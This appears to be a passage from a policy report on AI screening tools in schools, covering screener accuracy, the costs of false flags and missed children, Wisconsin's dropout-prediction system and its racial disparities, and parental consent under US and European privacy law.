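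3. How often the software marked a correctly read word wrong, and a misread word right, compared with human listeners who know the child's dialect.
4. The same results for the method that the software replaced.

The groups would have to be much larger than those in the studies above. To measure a sensitivity of about 80 percent to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 60 children with the condition in each group. If 10 percent of children have dyslexia, that means screening about 600 children per group. For autism, which affects 1 in 31 children, it means screening nearly 1,900. A large state could manage this for its main language groups, but several states would have to pool their results for smaller groups.

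Comparing individual words also requires either recordings or a second listener in the room. A district that saves no audio could have teachers score a sample of children live while the software scores them too.

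## What a wrong flag costs and what a missed child loses

A false positive can cause a family weeks of worry, take up hours of school staff time, and leave a child with a label. A missed child loses whatever help a flag would have brought. Where to set the threshold for a flag depends on how these harms compare. Researchers have measured only some of them, and some of the best evidence comes from a dropout-prediction system that Wisconsin ran for a decade.

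### Parents after a false alarm

Much of the evidence on parents comes from newborn screening, which tests a few drops of a baby's blood for rare diseases such as cystic fibrosis. *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results*, a review, describes an early American study in which 92 percent of parents felt relief after a second test ruled out cystic fibrosis, and 88 percent understood that their child did not have the disease. In a French study, parents' stress three months after the false alarm was no higher than the national level.

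Some parents go on worrying after a false positive. *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China* reports that 39 percent of mothers whose babies had false positives worried about their child's future development, compared with 10 percent of mothers of babies with normal results. Fathers in the two groups did not differ. Stress scores reached the clinical range for 17 percent of mothers in the false-positive group (only eight women) and for none in the other group.

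The babies with false positives also had three times as many hospital stays in their first six months. Their parents may have sought more care because they were anxious, but some of these babies may have been less healthy. *Constructing a Bioethical Framework to Evaluate and Optimise Newborn Bloodspot Screening* cites a larger study that adjusted for other differences between families and still found more outpatient and emergency visits after a false positive.

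How staff deliver the news seems to affect how parents react to a false positive. *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening* describes English interviews about screening for a severe immune disorder. Most parents were grateful for the test, but one mother "felt really angry that we'd been put through this awful period". Resentment was more common among parents who got the result while in hospital. According to *Preferences, attitudes and views regarding genetic newborn screening (gNBS) for rare diseases*, nearly half of parents with a false positive said that nobody had clearly explained why their baby needed another test. A school that explains a flag well and follows it up quickly can therefore probably reduce the harm from its false positives without changing the software.

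A flag for weak reading is surely less frightening than a possible fatal disease. But a second blood test can settle the question for a newborn, while a toddler flagged for autism may wait months for an evaluation. The French parents had recovered three months after a false alarm, but some families with an autism flag would still be waiting for an evaluation then.

### Labels, wasted places and queues

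Some critics think a flag can harm a child even when it is correct. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice no matter how accurate it is, because it carries forward a stigmatizing idea of the "dropout" that has a racial history. If so, counting only false positives understates the harm, and the help that follows a correct flag has to outweigh the harm of the label.

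A child who knows about a label may be discouraged by it, and a teacher who sees the label may expect less of the child. The teacher's expectations can fall even if the child and the parents never learn that the label exists.

Wrong flags also fill places in support programs that other children need. The National Research Council's *High School Dropout, Graduation, and Completion Rates* (2011) describes federally funded dropout-prevention programs that chose students using poor predictors of dropping out. The programs served students who would have stayed in school anyway and failed to reach those who most needed help.

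In a clinic, false positives lengthen the wait for children who do need help. If SenseToKnow, the tablet app for autism, screened 3,100 ordinary toddlers as accurately as it did in clinics, it would flag 664 of them, 88 correctly. A clinic that could evaluate 20 children a week would need about 33 weeks to see all 664. If it saw them in random order, an autistic child would wait about four months on average. If it had to see only the 88 correctly flagged children, the average wait would be about two weeks. Loosening a test's threshold to catch a few more children can therefore delay help for those it was already catching.

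### What a missed child loses

Valerie Gregory, a mother in Syracuse, New York, took her son to regular check-ups for a year and a half without seeing a developmental questionnaire. She filled one in at a playgroup in less than 20 minutes and learned that he was behind in walking and far behind in speech. She credits the therapies that followed with giving him a much stronger start at school. Carr (2026), in *Most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays*, uses her story to illustrate what screening can do. One case cannot show how the boy would have developed without therapy, since some children with early delays catch up without it.

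Many children miss the recommended screening. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended 25 years ago that parents complete developmental questionnaires at regular check-ups. In the 2024 federal survey that Carr cites, just over 36 percent of parents of young children nationwide said they had completed one in the previous 12 months. In New York the figure was about 28 percent, and only four states had lower rates.

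The survey may undercount screening, because parents can forget a form or not know what it was for. In a 2020 study, nearly two-thirds of paediatricians reported doing some developmental screening. Both figures could be accurate, since paediatricians who screen some patients may not screen them all.

Low coverage can leave more children without help than an inaccurate test does. Suppose only 28 percent of children with a delay are screened, with a questionnaire that catches 80 percent of those it reaches. It will find about 22 of every 100 children with a delay. A weaker questionnaire that catches 60 percent would find 60 if it reached every child. The survey covers only one year, so some children not screened that year will be screened in another. Reaching more children does not require AI. Help Me Grow, a network in New York and 29 other states, is trying to do so by taking ordinary questionnaires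 to places such as libraries, zoos and farmers' markets.

How much a missed child loses depends on how long the delay lasts and whether the help works. Rhinehart and Gotlieb warned that children with dyslexia may miss the years when help works best. A system that tests children three times a year gives the school another chance to identify the child within months, so a child missed in autumn may lose one term of extra lessons. The loss is greater if a "low risk" result reassures a worried parent or teacher who would otherwise have kept looking.

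### When to flag a child

A simple rule uses these costs to set the threshold for flagging a child. Let *p* be the probability that a child has the need, given all the data the system has. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of missing a child who has the need, each measured against the right decision for that child.

If the system flags the child, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does not, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

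*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a child is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent.

Weather forecasters use a version of the same rule. Roulston and Smith apply it to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. If each alarm takes six villagers away from an hour's work at $10 an hour, it costs $60. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in all. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of his alarms could be false.

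In practice fewer alarms would be false, because 10 percent is the lowest probability that justifies a warning and many warnings would have a higher one. But the fable also shows the rule's weakness, because the villagers stop responding and then even a correct alarm is useless. If teachers start to ignore a screener that is often wrong, a higher threshold with fewer flags may get help to more children.

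The right threshold also depends on what the school will do in response to a flag. An extra reading lesson does little harm to a child who doesn't need it. A referral to special education takes many hours of staff time, may frighten the parents and can leave the child with a lasting label. The ratios below are only illustrations.

| Response to a flag | How many times worse a miss is than a false positive | Act when the probability of need is above |
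|---|---|---|
| Extra reading lesson | 19 | 5% |
| Second, fuller test | 9 | 10% |
| Special-education referral | 2 | 33% |

A child with a 20 percent chance of having a reading difficulty should get the extra lesson and the second test but not yet the referral. Suppose the second test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and its errors are independent of the first test's. A positive result would raise the probability to 67 percent, enough for a referral. A negative result would lower it to about 5 percent, where it is unclear whether even the extra lesson is worthwhile. A school that uses one threshold for all three responses will either refer too many children or give extra lessons to too few.

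Applying the rule requires a real probability, which many screeners do not provide. A percentile, for example, does not directly measure a child's chance of having dyslexia. The rule also assumes that help is available for every flagged child. If a reading group has six places, the teacher should give them to the six children likely to gain most, whatever the threshold.

When developers choose a threshold, they weigh missed children against false positives, even if they never discuss how bad each error is. SenseToKnow's threshold, for example, gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity. For a condition with base rate *b*, this is the right choice only if a miss is (1 − *b*) ÷ *b* times as bad as a false positive. At autism's base rate of 1 in 31, that means missing one autistic child is as bad as 30 false positives. That may be reasonable, but parents and clinicians can hardly debate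 it unless someone states it.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

In 2011, Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling school districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Governor Scott Walker cut the grants along with nearly $800 million in other school funding. The department turned to prediction instead, and in 2012 it began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS.

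Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each student's chance of graduating from high school within four years. *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, lists the main inputs: absences, suspensions and expulsions, moves between schools or districts, and scores on state English and mathematics tests, all from the previous year. The model also used the student's school and demographics, including race, gender and family income. The Markup found that the department's guide for schools did not mention race, gender or eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches.

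Schools received a score from 0 to 100 for each student in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15), with a colour for the level of risk. The department set the dividing line at 78.5, though schools could set their own, and allowed for a margin of error, usually about 3 points. Students whose score plus the margin was below the line were red, or high risk. Those whose score minus the margin was above it were green, or low risk, and the rest were yellow.

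*Of Needles and Haystacks* (Knowles, 2015) described the design of Wisconsin's warning system and criticized previous systems for balancing correct flags and false alarms badly. Wisconsin chose its models by how well they separated graduates from other students across all possible thresholds. That method can pick the best model, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use. According to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), the department chose a threshold of 78.5 to get a suitable number of students into each category.

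Even a cutoff chosen for the group sizes it produces implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. With a margin of 3 points, the system labelled a student high risk when the estimated chance of not graduating on time passed 24.5 percent. By the threshold rule, that makes sense if missing a student who won't graduate on time is about three times as bad as flagging one who will. But the scores underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, so the real chance of not doing so at the cutoff was lower than 24.5 percent and the implied ratio was higher.

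In practice, the harm from a false positive varied from school to school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, a summary for schools, compares a flag to a car's "check engine" light, which calls for a closer look. A closer look does little harm even when it isn't needed, so a low threshold is reasonable. But a wrong flag could do far more harm in Racine, where middle schools once used the scores to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

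### How often the scores were wrong, and for whom

The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, reported that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. Perdomo and colleagues found a slightly lower error rate among about 215,000 eighth-graders from four cohorts. Just under 70 percent of the high-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group.

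The scores did sort students by risk. Students labelled high risk were about ten times as likely as those labelled low risk not to graduate on time. Even so, well over half of the high-risk students graduated on time. Some may have done so because the flag brought them help, in which case a few of the flags counted as errors actually worked.

The department promised in its summary that the system would identify over 6 in 10 of the students who would drop out or graduate late. Perdomo and colleagues' figures suggest that it reached that share only if moderate-risk students count as identified, since the high-risk label alone covered roughly half.

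Wisconsin's own 2021 analysis of its early warning system for potential dropouts found that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* gives these figures in its summary of The Markup's investigation.

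Perdomo and colleagues found another racial bias, which made White students look worse off. Among students with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating on time, White students scored around 35 and non-White students closer to 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, although both groups faced the same risk.

The two findings are compatible. Fewer Black students than White students in Wisconsin graduate on time, so the model gave low scores to many more Black students, including many who went on to graduate. Yet among students with the same real risk, it exaggerated the risk of White students more than that of non-White students. If the state had corrected this and kept flagging the same number of students, some flags would have moved from White to non-White students. Black students would probably have had more false alarms and more offers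 of help, which would be an improvement only if the help benefited them more than the label harmed them.

Students who learned about the system mostly talked about the label. "It makes the students of color feel like they're separated," Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a high school in Kenosha, told The Markup. Kennise Perry had a difficult childhood and thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. She credited people who gave her a second chance, and said that labelling students meant not giving them one.

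Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, Black students at Cudahy High School near Milwaukee, first heard of DEWS from a reporter. In an account for The Markup, Newton wrote that calling students "high risk" does not motivate them to graduate. Townsend thought the state should use its predictions to improve conditions in places like the north side of Milwaukee, where she had gone to school. She also described a counsellor who would not recommend her for advanced courses after a year of uneven grades. Newton and her parents encouraged her, and she took two anyway and enjoyed them. The counsellor's advice had no known connection to DEWS, but critics fear that a red label could encourage similarly low expectations.

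These students were reacting to the system's existence and its use of race. Their accounts do not show how a student responds to seeing a red label beside their own name, or how many students ever saw one.

### Whether the label helped students graduate

Earlier trials of similar systems had found small benefits. In 2014 the US Department of Education began a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. About half the schools, chosen at random, introduced a warning system. Perdomo and colleagues write that after a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says the system also reduced course failures. Bowers, writing for the OECD, reports that a later trial in 41 schools found no significant difference in course failures or credits earned. Neither trial was long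 enough to measure graduation.

Wisconsin's records went back far enough, but the state had introduced the system everywhere without a randomized trial. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used the cutoff between the high-risk and moderate-risk labels as a natural experiment, a method called regression discontinuity. A student with an adjusted score of 78.4 is labeled high-risk, while one with 78.6 is labeled moderate-risk. The two are otherwise nearly identical, so if graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label and whatever followed from it are the likely cause.

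The researchers compared students within one point of the line, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

| Change in label | Students | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

If the 4.8-point estimate is right, one more student graduated on time for every 21 near the cutoff who got the high-risk label. That would be a large effect for a label, about the same as the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no benefit.

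The study's best estimate was that the system raised graduation rates, but it could not prove a benefit. Some reports wrongly treated this as evidence that there was none. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, wrote that the system "has had no effect on graduation rates for students it labels high risk", and Privacy International repeated that it had not improved them. García Mathewson, also writing for The Markup, later put it more accurately, saying that the label "may not have helped students at all". In the abstract of the version published in June 2025, Perdomo and colleagues still describe a possible single-digit gain and say that they cannot reliably rule out no benefit.

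The study had too little data near the cutoff to settle the question. The width of the confidence interval implies that a real gain of 5 points would have produced a statistically significant result less than a third of the time. The gain would have had to be nearly 10 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting it.

The estimate is also evidence on whether labels hold students back. If red labels had badly discouraged students or their teachers, fewer students just below the line would have graduated. The interval includes a loss of about 2 points, but a much larger one is unlikely. This applies only to students near the line, and graduation rates don't show whether a label hurt a student who graduated anyway.

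Any benefit was probably smaller than it could have been. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, wrote that the link between the scores and help for students was weaker than it could be, and that the state could do little to make schools act. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Even if the label raised graduation rates, the state therefore cannot find out whether tutoring, counselling or something else was responsible.

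### Sending help to schools instead

Perdomo's case for using data on whole schools is based on a comparison of two models. The researchers trained one on everything known about each student and the other only on school and district facts such as school size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students, and each model flagged the 11 percent with the highest predicted risk, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk.

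| | Chosen by individual data | Chosen by school and district data |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model identified students at somewhat higher risk, but the researchers argue that this hardly matters. If a tutoring program raised the graduation chances of any student not already close to 100 percent by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 students from either group would produce 50 more graduates. The school-based group might even respond better, because its students were closer to meeting the requirements.

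The argument depends on the program adding the same 5 points for everyone. If it instead helped one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, it would produce about 49 additional graduates per 1,000 students in the group chosen by individual data and 40 in the other. Using individual scores would therefore produce about a fifth more additional graduates. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear sign that the label's effect differed between groups of students, but their estimates were so uncertain that they could easily have missed a difference.

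School-based targeting also overlooks struggling students in successful districts. About 10 percent of the students in the test were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90 percent. Perdomo and colleagues accept this drawback but point out that these students' schools have more resources and fewer students in difficulty, so staff are more likely to have time for them.

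In return, the state would not need detailed records on each student, and it could begin when children first enrol. It could also concentrate its help on a few schools, since five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. The researchers caution against applying their result to places as different as New York City.

The proposal resembles both Townsend's suggestion and the grants the department asked for in 2011. It would still need money. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin already has several ways to identify students who need help, so its main difficulty is finding help that reliably changes their lives.

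On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from its dashboards, along with those of a similar system for college and career readiness. In a letter to districts, it called this a pause to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff and the students they serve". The letter did not mention race or accuracy. In August 2026 the department still described the future of both systems on its website as under evaluation, and advised districts to use their own data to prevent dropouts.

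## Who can give permission: parents, schools and the child

Nobody can consent to an assessment without knowing that it exists. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, the Wisconsin students, had no chance to object to their state's dropout scores because they first heard of them from a reporter. Consent also depends on what happens if a parent refuses. A parent may sign reluctantly if the child would otherwise get no screening or wait months for a substitute. Because these systems can assess a child for years, parents also need a way to withdraw consent later.

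Withdrawing permission only partly undoes an assessment. A parent who withdraws it in January can stop the winter and spring tests, and the company can delete the autumn recording. But the flag from the autumn test may already have changed the child's lessons and the teacher's expectations. If the company has used the recording to improve its speech model, deleting the file won't reverse that improvement. The permission given before the first session therefore matters most, though parents know least about the software at that point.

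One signature can also permit more than a parent intends. In August 2026 the Illinois State Board of Education advised districts that permission to take part in a mental health screening is legally distinct from consent to store, share or act on the results, according to the law firm Franczek's *ISBE and U.S. Department of Education Guidance on Student Mental Health Screenings*. The same distinction makes sense for a reading test. A parent might want the teacher to see the score but not want the company to learn from the recording, and a form with a single box doesn't allow that choice.

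### When a company counts as a school official

American schools can usually share a child's data with a testing company without asking the parents. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law from 1974, generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable information from a student's records. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) makes an exception for "school officials" with "legitimate educational interests", and a contractor can qualify as a school official. Schools had long treated their suppliers as school officials when the Education Department formally recognised the practice in 2008, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* Bus companies and parent volunteers can also qualify as school officials.

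The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* lists four conditions an outside company must meet to qualify as one. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a reading screener such as Amira.

| Condition | Application to a reading screener |
|---|---|
| The company does work for which the school would otherwise use employees | Easy to meet, since teachers also give reading tests |
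| The school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records | Depends on the contract, and on whether the district can check |
| The company uses the data only for the purpose for which the school shared it, and obeys limits on passing it on | Hardest to judge if recordings also help to improve the product |
| The company fits the description of a school official in the school's annual FERPA notice | Easy for the school, but few parents will connect that notice with a cartoon character who listens to their child |

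The exception covers who may receive the data, not whether the school should have recorded the child, because FERPA mainly governs access to records and their disclosure.

Parents have a right under FERPA to inspect their child's records. In a letter of 26 August 2026 to state and district officials, quoted by Deseret News (2026), the Education Department wrote that these records include all information "directly related to a student" that a school maintains, with limited exceptions. By that definition, parents can ask to see a dyslexia risk index or a daily dropout score, but they are unlikely to ask if they don't know it exists.

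Parents have more say if a flag leads to an evaluation for special education, because the federal special-education law requires their informed consent before a school first evaluates a child. The law doesn't require consent when a teacher or specialist screens a child to choose teaching strategies. A parent can therefore stop the fuller assessment that might correct a false positive, but has no equivalent right under that law to stop the screening that produced it.

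### Whether a school can consent for parents under COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a commercial online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. Since 2013, the federal COPPA rule has counted an audio file of a child's voice as personal information. The argument in New Mexico over whether Amira's recordings are "biometric" therefore makes little difference to whether COPPA covers them.

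The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has since tightened the rule. Most of the changes became binding on 22 April 2026, according to the law firm Cravath's *Data Privacy and Security Review* (2026). Biometric identifiers now count as personal information, and companies need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.

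FTC guidance has long allowed a school to consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. The commission proposed adding this to the COPPA rule but left it out of the amendments it adopted in 2025, so the practice still rests on guidance. Whether a company may use children's recordings to improve a reading test is disputed, since doing so can benefit both the school and the company's sales. Using the recordings for advertising would clearly fall outside the guidance. In 2023 the FTC took action against Edmodo, a classroom platform, for using children's data in advertising and for leaving schools to handle the consent that COPPA required.

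School consent makes a universal test practical because the company does not need a signature from every family. But in a compulsory program, the institution that requires the test also agrees to it on the child's behalf. School consent may be defensible for a spelling app that a teacher has chosen and can drop. It offers little protection when a state orders every district to use one product, because the district is no freer to refuse than the parent.

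COPPA covers only information that a service collects online from children, so it generally would not apply to a dropout score calculated from attendance and grades that staff entered.

### The August 2026 letter on mental health surveys

Federal law is stricter about assessing students' mental health than about assessing their reading. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of pupil rights* (2016), a section usually called the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), a school needs a parent's prior written consent before it can require a student to "submit to a survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals information about any of eight sensitive subjects, including "mental or psychological problems of the student or the student's family". For other surveys on these subjects, the district need only notify parents and let them opt out.

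Schools had therefore been able to give students optional surveys unless their parents opted out. NYC Public Schools' *Annual PPRA Notification (School Year 2025-26)*, for example, promised parents notice of optional surveys on protected subjects and a chance to opt out.

The Education Department rejected that approach in its August letter. The department will treat mental health screenings and other surveys on protected subjects as "required" even when a school presents them as optional, Naaz Modan reported in the trade publication K-12 Dive (*Mental health screenings, surveys require parental consent, Education Department says*, 2026). It reasoned that a student may feel pressured to take part by peers, by a wish to please a favourite teacher, or by "the authority a teacher or school official holds". In *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools and Annual Update* (2026), Ellerson Ng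 told education agencies that they would now need written consent and could no longer rely on an opt-out.

The department also widened the range of surveys covered by the PPRA. Lawyers had typically applied it only to activities that the department funded, according to EducationCounsel (2026), a consultancy. The letter applies it to a survey whether or not the school pays for the survey with federal education money. The department argues that most public schools receive federal funds in some form, according to the Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026).

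Such a letter sets out the department's interpretation and does not change the statute, but schools still have reason to take it seriously. In October the departments of Justice and Education threatened federal funds over mental health screenings, citing "patterns of noncompliance" (Modan, 2026, *Trump administration threatens federal funds over mental health screenings*). On 2 December the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that surveys revealing certain sensitive information require parents' permission. Such an opinion isn't binding but signals the positions the department will take in court (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*). Under the statute, the government may end funding only if a school has broken the law and voluntary means cannot bring it into compliance.

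The dispute is mostly about gender identity, and its effect on screening for depression or developmental needs is largely incidental. Still, the concern about refusals has some basis. An opt-out works only if the school keeps track of it and follows it, and the U.S. Department of Education found that Burlington Public Schools in Massachusetts had violated parental-rights law by failing to honour parents' requests to keep their children out of a 2025 survey.

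### Does the letter reach software that asks nothing?

The department was writing about questions that adults ask students. Some software could infer a student's state of mind without asking anything, by using typed messages, a camera or the pattern of their work. It is not settled whether a school would need written consent for that.

The wording of the statute suggests that it applies even when the student isn't asked to answer a question. It covers an "analysis" as well as a survey, and the test is whether the analysis "reveals" a protected subject. The department's argument about pressure applies even more strongly here, because a student can leave a survey question blank but cannot decline an analysis they don't know about.

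An older regulation, reproduced by Montana State University, supports a narrower reading. It covers psychological tests whose "primary purpose" is to reveal the protected information. It defines such a test as a method "not directly related to academic instruction" and designed to elicit information about attitudes, habits, traits, opinions, beliefs or feelings. Software that analyzes existing records arguably doesn't elicit information, so this definition may not cover it.

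But the regulation matches an earlier version of the statute. In 1994, Congress replaced the words about psychiatric and psychological testing with "survey, analysis, or evaluation." The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of students’ privacy in examination, testing, or treatment* (2013) still had the old wording. A court could reasonably decide that the old definition no longer limits the newer, broader phrase.

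So a school that used software to scan students' messages for signs of depression without written consent would be taking a legal risk. The case of an autism tool used in class is less clear. EducationCounsel quotes the August letter as listing questions about "social interactions" among the indicators of psychological states, and autism tools measure social behaviour. A dropout score probably falls outside the consent rule, because it predicts graduation from facts the school already holds.

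Reading screeners probably fall outside as well, since reading is academic instruction. But a lawyer could argue that a dyslexia flag reveals a psychological problem, because federal special-education law defines a specific learning disability, a category that includes dyslexia, as a disorder in "basic psychological processes". That argument would be weak for a test of letter sounds, but stronger for a risk index that a company markets as a sign of dyslexia.

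The PPRA has two exceptions relevant to school tests, but neither excuses a test that reveals mental or psychological problems from the consent rule. The first excludes academic tests from "instructional material", so parents cannot use their right to inspect such material to see the questions. Under the second, the law's rules on marketing and selling student information do not apply to data that a company collects exclusively to develop, evaluate or provide educational products. Those rules would therefore not stop a company from using recordings solely to improve a reading test.

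### Why European law often does not rely on consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The preamble adds that consent should not be the legal basis for using someone's data where there is a clear imbalance of power between that person and the organisation using the data, in particular where the organisation is a public authority.

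Sweden's data-protection authority applied this in 2019 to a high school in Skellefteå that had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 students for three weeks. The school had obtained consent, but the authority decided it was invalid because students depend on their school, and fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €19,000). It also considered the cameras disproportionate, since a teacher can take attendance by other means.

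A public school in Europe would therefore usually justify the processing on a different legal basis, that it is necessary for a task in the public interest. The task needs a foundation in law, and the school has to show that it could not reasonably do the job with less data. The GDPR requires a further justification for health data, which would include an autism flag and perhaps a dyslexia flag. Explicit consent is one option, but it raises the same doubt about whether consent is freely given.

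Parents can still object to processing that is based on a public task. The school must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the child's interests. This gives parents less control than a veto would, but the school has to justify the system even if every parent has signed a consent letter, which protects children whose parents never read it. New Mexico's lawmakers asked for parental consent, a safeguard that European regulators might not accept on its own.

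### San Francisco's arrangement

California requires every district to screen children from kindergarten to second grade for risk of reading difficulties, using a test from a state-approved list. The San Francisco Unified School District's *K-2 Reading Difficulties Risk Screener* describes how the district does this in 2026–27. First- and second-graders take Amira, an AI test, between 5 and 30 October. Kindergartners, whose speech is hardest for software to recognise, take DIBELS, which a teacher gives, in January and February.

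The district messages parents at least 15 days before each testing period, which means by 20 September for the October tests. The notice tells them how to opt out. The district promises results within 45 days after the testing period ends. If parents of a first- or second-grader do not want the software, they have two choices on the same form.

- A trained teacher comes to the school, tests the child individually with a paper version of Amira and writes down the answers. Nobody records the child's voice.
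- The child takes no reading screener at all, an option that state law gives every family.

This arrangement does well on two of the conditions for real consent. A parent such as Sally DeRadke in Albuquerque, who wanted her child tested but not by AI, could choose that. Parents also get a notice before each testing period, so they have regular chances to change their minds. Its weakness is that silence counts as a yes, so if a family misses the message, their child goes into the software group without the family having decided anything.

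The information for parents is also unclear in places. The schedule lists one testing period for each grade, but an answer further down says that students are screened several times a year. The district says that recordings are "never used to publicly train AI models", and also that anonymised features derived from children's data help to improve Amira's models. Parents have to read both statements closely to learn that accepting the test means contributing to the product in this way. The choices listed do not include accepting the test but refusing this use of the data.

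A family may have to refuse more than once, too. Children who need extra help may receive Amira's online tutoring, which also listens to them read. A child who takes the paper test to avoid the software could be flagged as needing help and then be given the same software for tutoring. A good form would ask about both the test and the tutoring.

### What an opt-in costs

Suppose a district has 100 children with a reading difficulty and requires a signed form before testing anyone. If the families of 60 of these children return it, even a perfect test would miss the other 40. A test with 80 percent sensitivity would find 48 of the 60, so the district would miss 52 of the 100 overall.

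The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that five families refuse under an opt-out and that the teacher's test is as sensitive as the software.

| Arrangement | Tested by software | Tested by a teacher | Not tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, nothing for the others | 60 | 0 | 40 | 48 |
| Opt-out, nothing for those who refuse | 95 | 0 | 5 | 76 |
| Opt-out, with a teacher's test instead | 95 | 5 | 0 | 80 |
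| Opt-in, with a teacher's test for everyone else | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

The last two rows show the same number of children found, but they differ in how much of teachers' time they require and in how families who do not reply are treated. If 400 of 1,000 families do not return the form and an individual test takes 20 minutes, each round of testing takes about 133 hours, or 400 hours a year for three rounds. A district would need this time to make sure that no recording happens without a parent's agreement, and some districts would rather use it to teach children to read.

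A return rate of 60 percent is realistic. In school surveys that require parents to opt in ("active consent"), participation has commonly been between 30 and 60 percent, compared with 80 percent or more when parents can opt out ("passive consent"). Many of those surveys asked about drugs or sex, so participation might be higher for a reading test. Asking parents directly also seems to help. When the SenseToKnow researchers invited families at toddlers' check-ups, only 28 percent declined.

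At the same overall return rate, the district misses more children with the need, and its flags are slightly less accurate, if those children's families return fewer of their forms than other families do. Imagine 1,000 children, 100 of whom have the need, and an overall return rate of 70 percent. If families of children with the need return only 60 percent of their forms, the district tests 60 of those children and 640 of the others. At a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, it flags 48 children correctly and 64 wrongly. That makes 43 percent of its flags correct, compared with 47 percent if every family had signed.

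An unreturned form also doesn't reliably show what a parent wants. The parent may be refusing, but may equally have never received the form or be unable to read the language it is written in. If a teacher phones the 40 families who did not reply in the first example and half of them agree, the software reaches 80 children instead of 60. A district that uses an opt-in should therefore count refusals and missing replies separately, and follow up only with the families who did not reply.

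A substitute test does not solve the consent problem for mental health screening, because under the August letter the subject of the questions triggers the consent rule. A paper questionnaire needs a signature just as an app does. If 40 percent of students' forms are not returned, a district has no obvious way to screen those students. This will matter in Illinois, which plans to require districts to offer annual mental health screening to students in grades 3 to 12 from 2027–28.

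Some states set their own rules. Utah requires parental consent for mental health screening and keeps the results out of certain student records, according to the Education Commission of the States' *Measuring Students’ Mental Health While Protecting Their Privacy*. Utah also requires consent even for anonymous surveys on protected subjects, while New Jersey requires districts to notify parents of such surveys. An anonymous survey cannot label a child, so Utah's stricter rule instead protects a parent's control over which questions a school asks.

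### What parents say when researchers ask

Parents in interviews have been more willing to share recordings than the anger in New Mexico might suggest. Van Dommelen and colleagues interviewed 28 people in the Netherlands, 17 of them parents. Most of the parents would share audio or video of their child for AI analysis, but they wanted a clear explanation of how the service would use the data. Some preferred audio because they found it less intrusive than video. Several wanted to see a proven record before trusting the results, and a few said their trust in the AI depended on their trust in their health professional.

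The nine professionals were more cautious. They worried that a tool could make parents more anxious and that some parents would not be able to use it properly.

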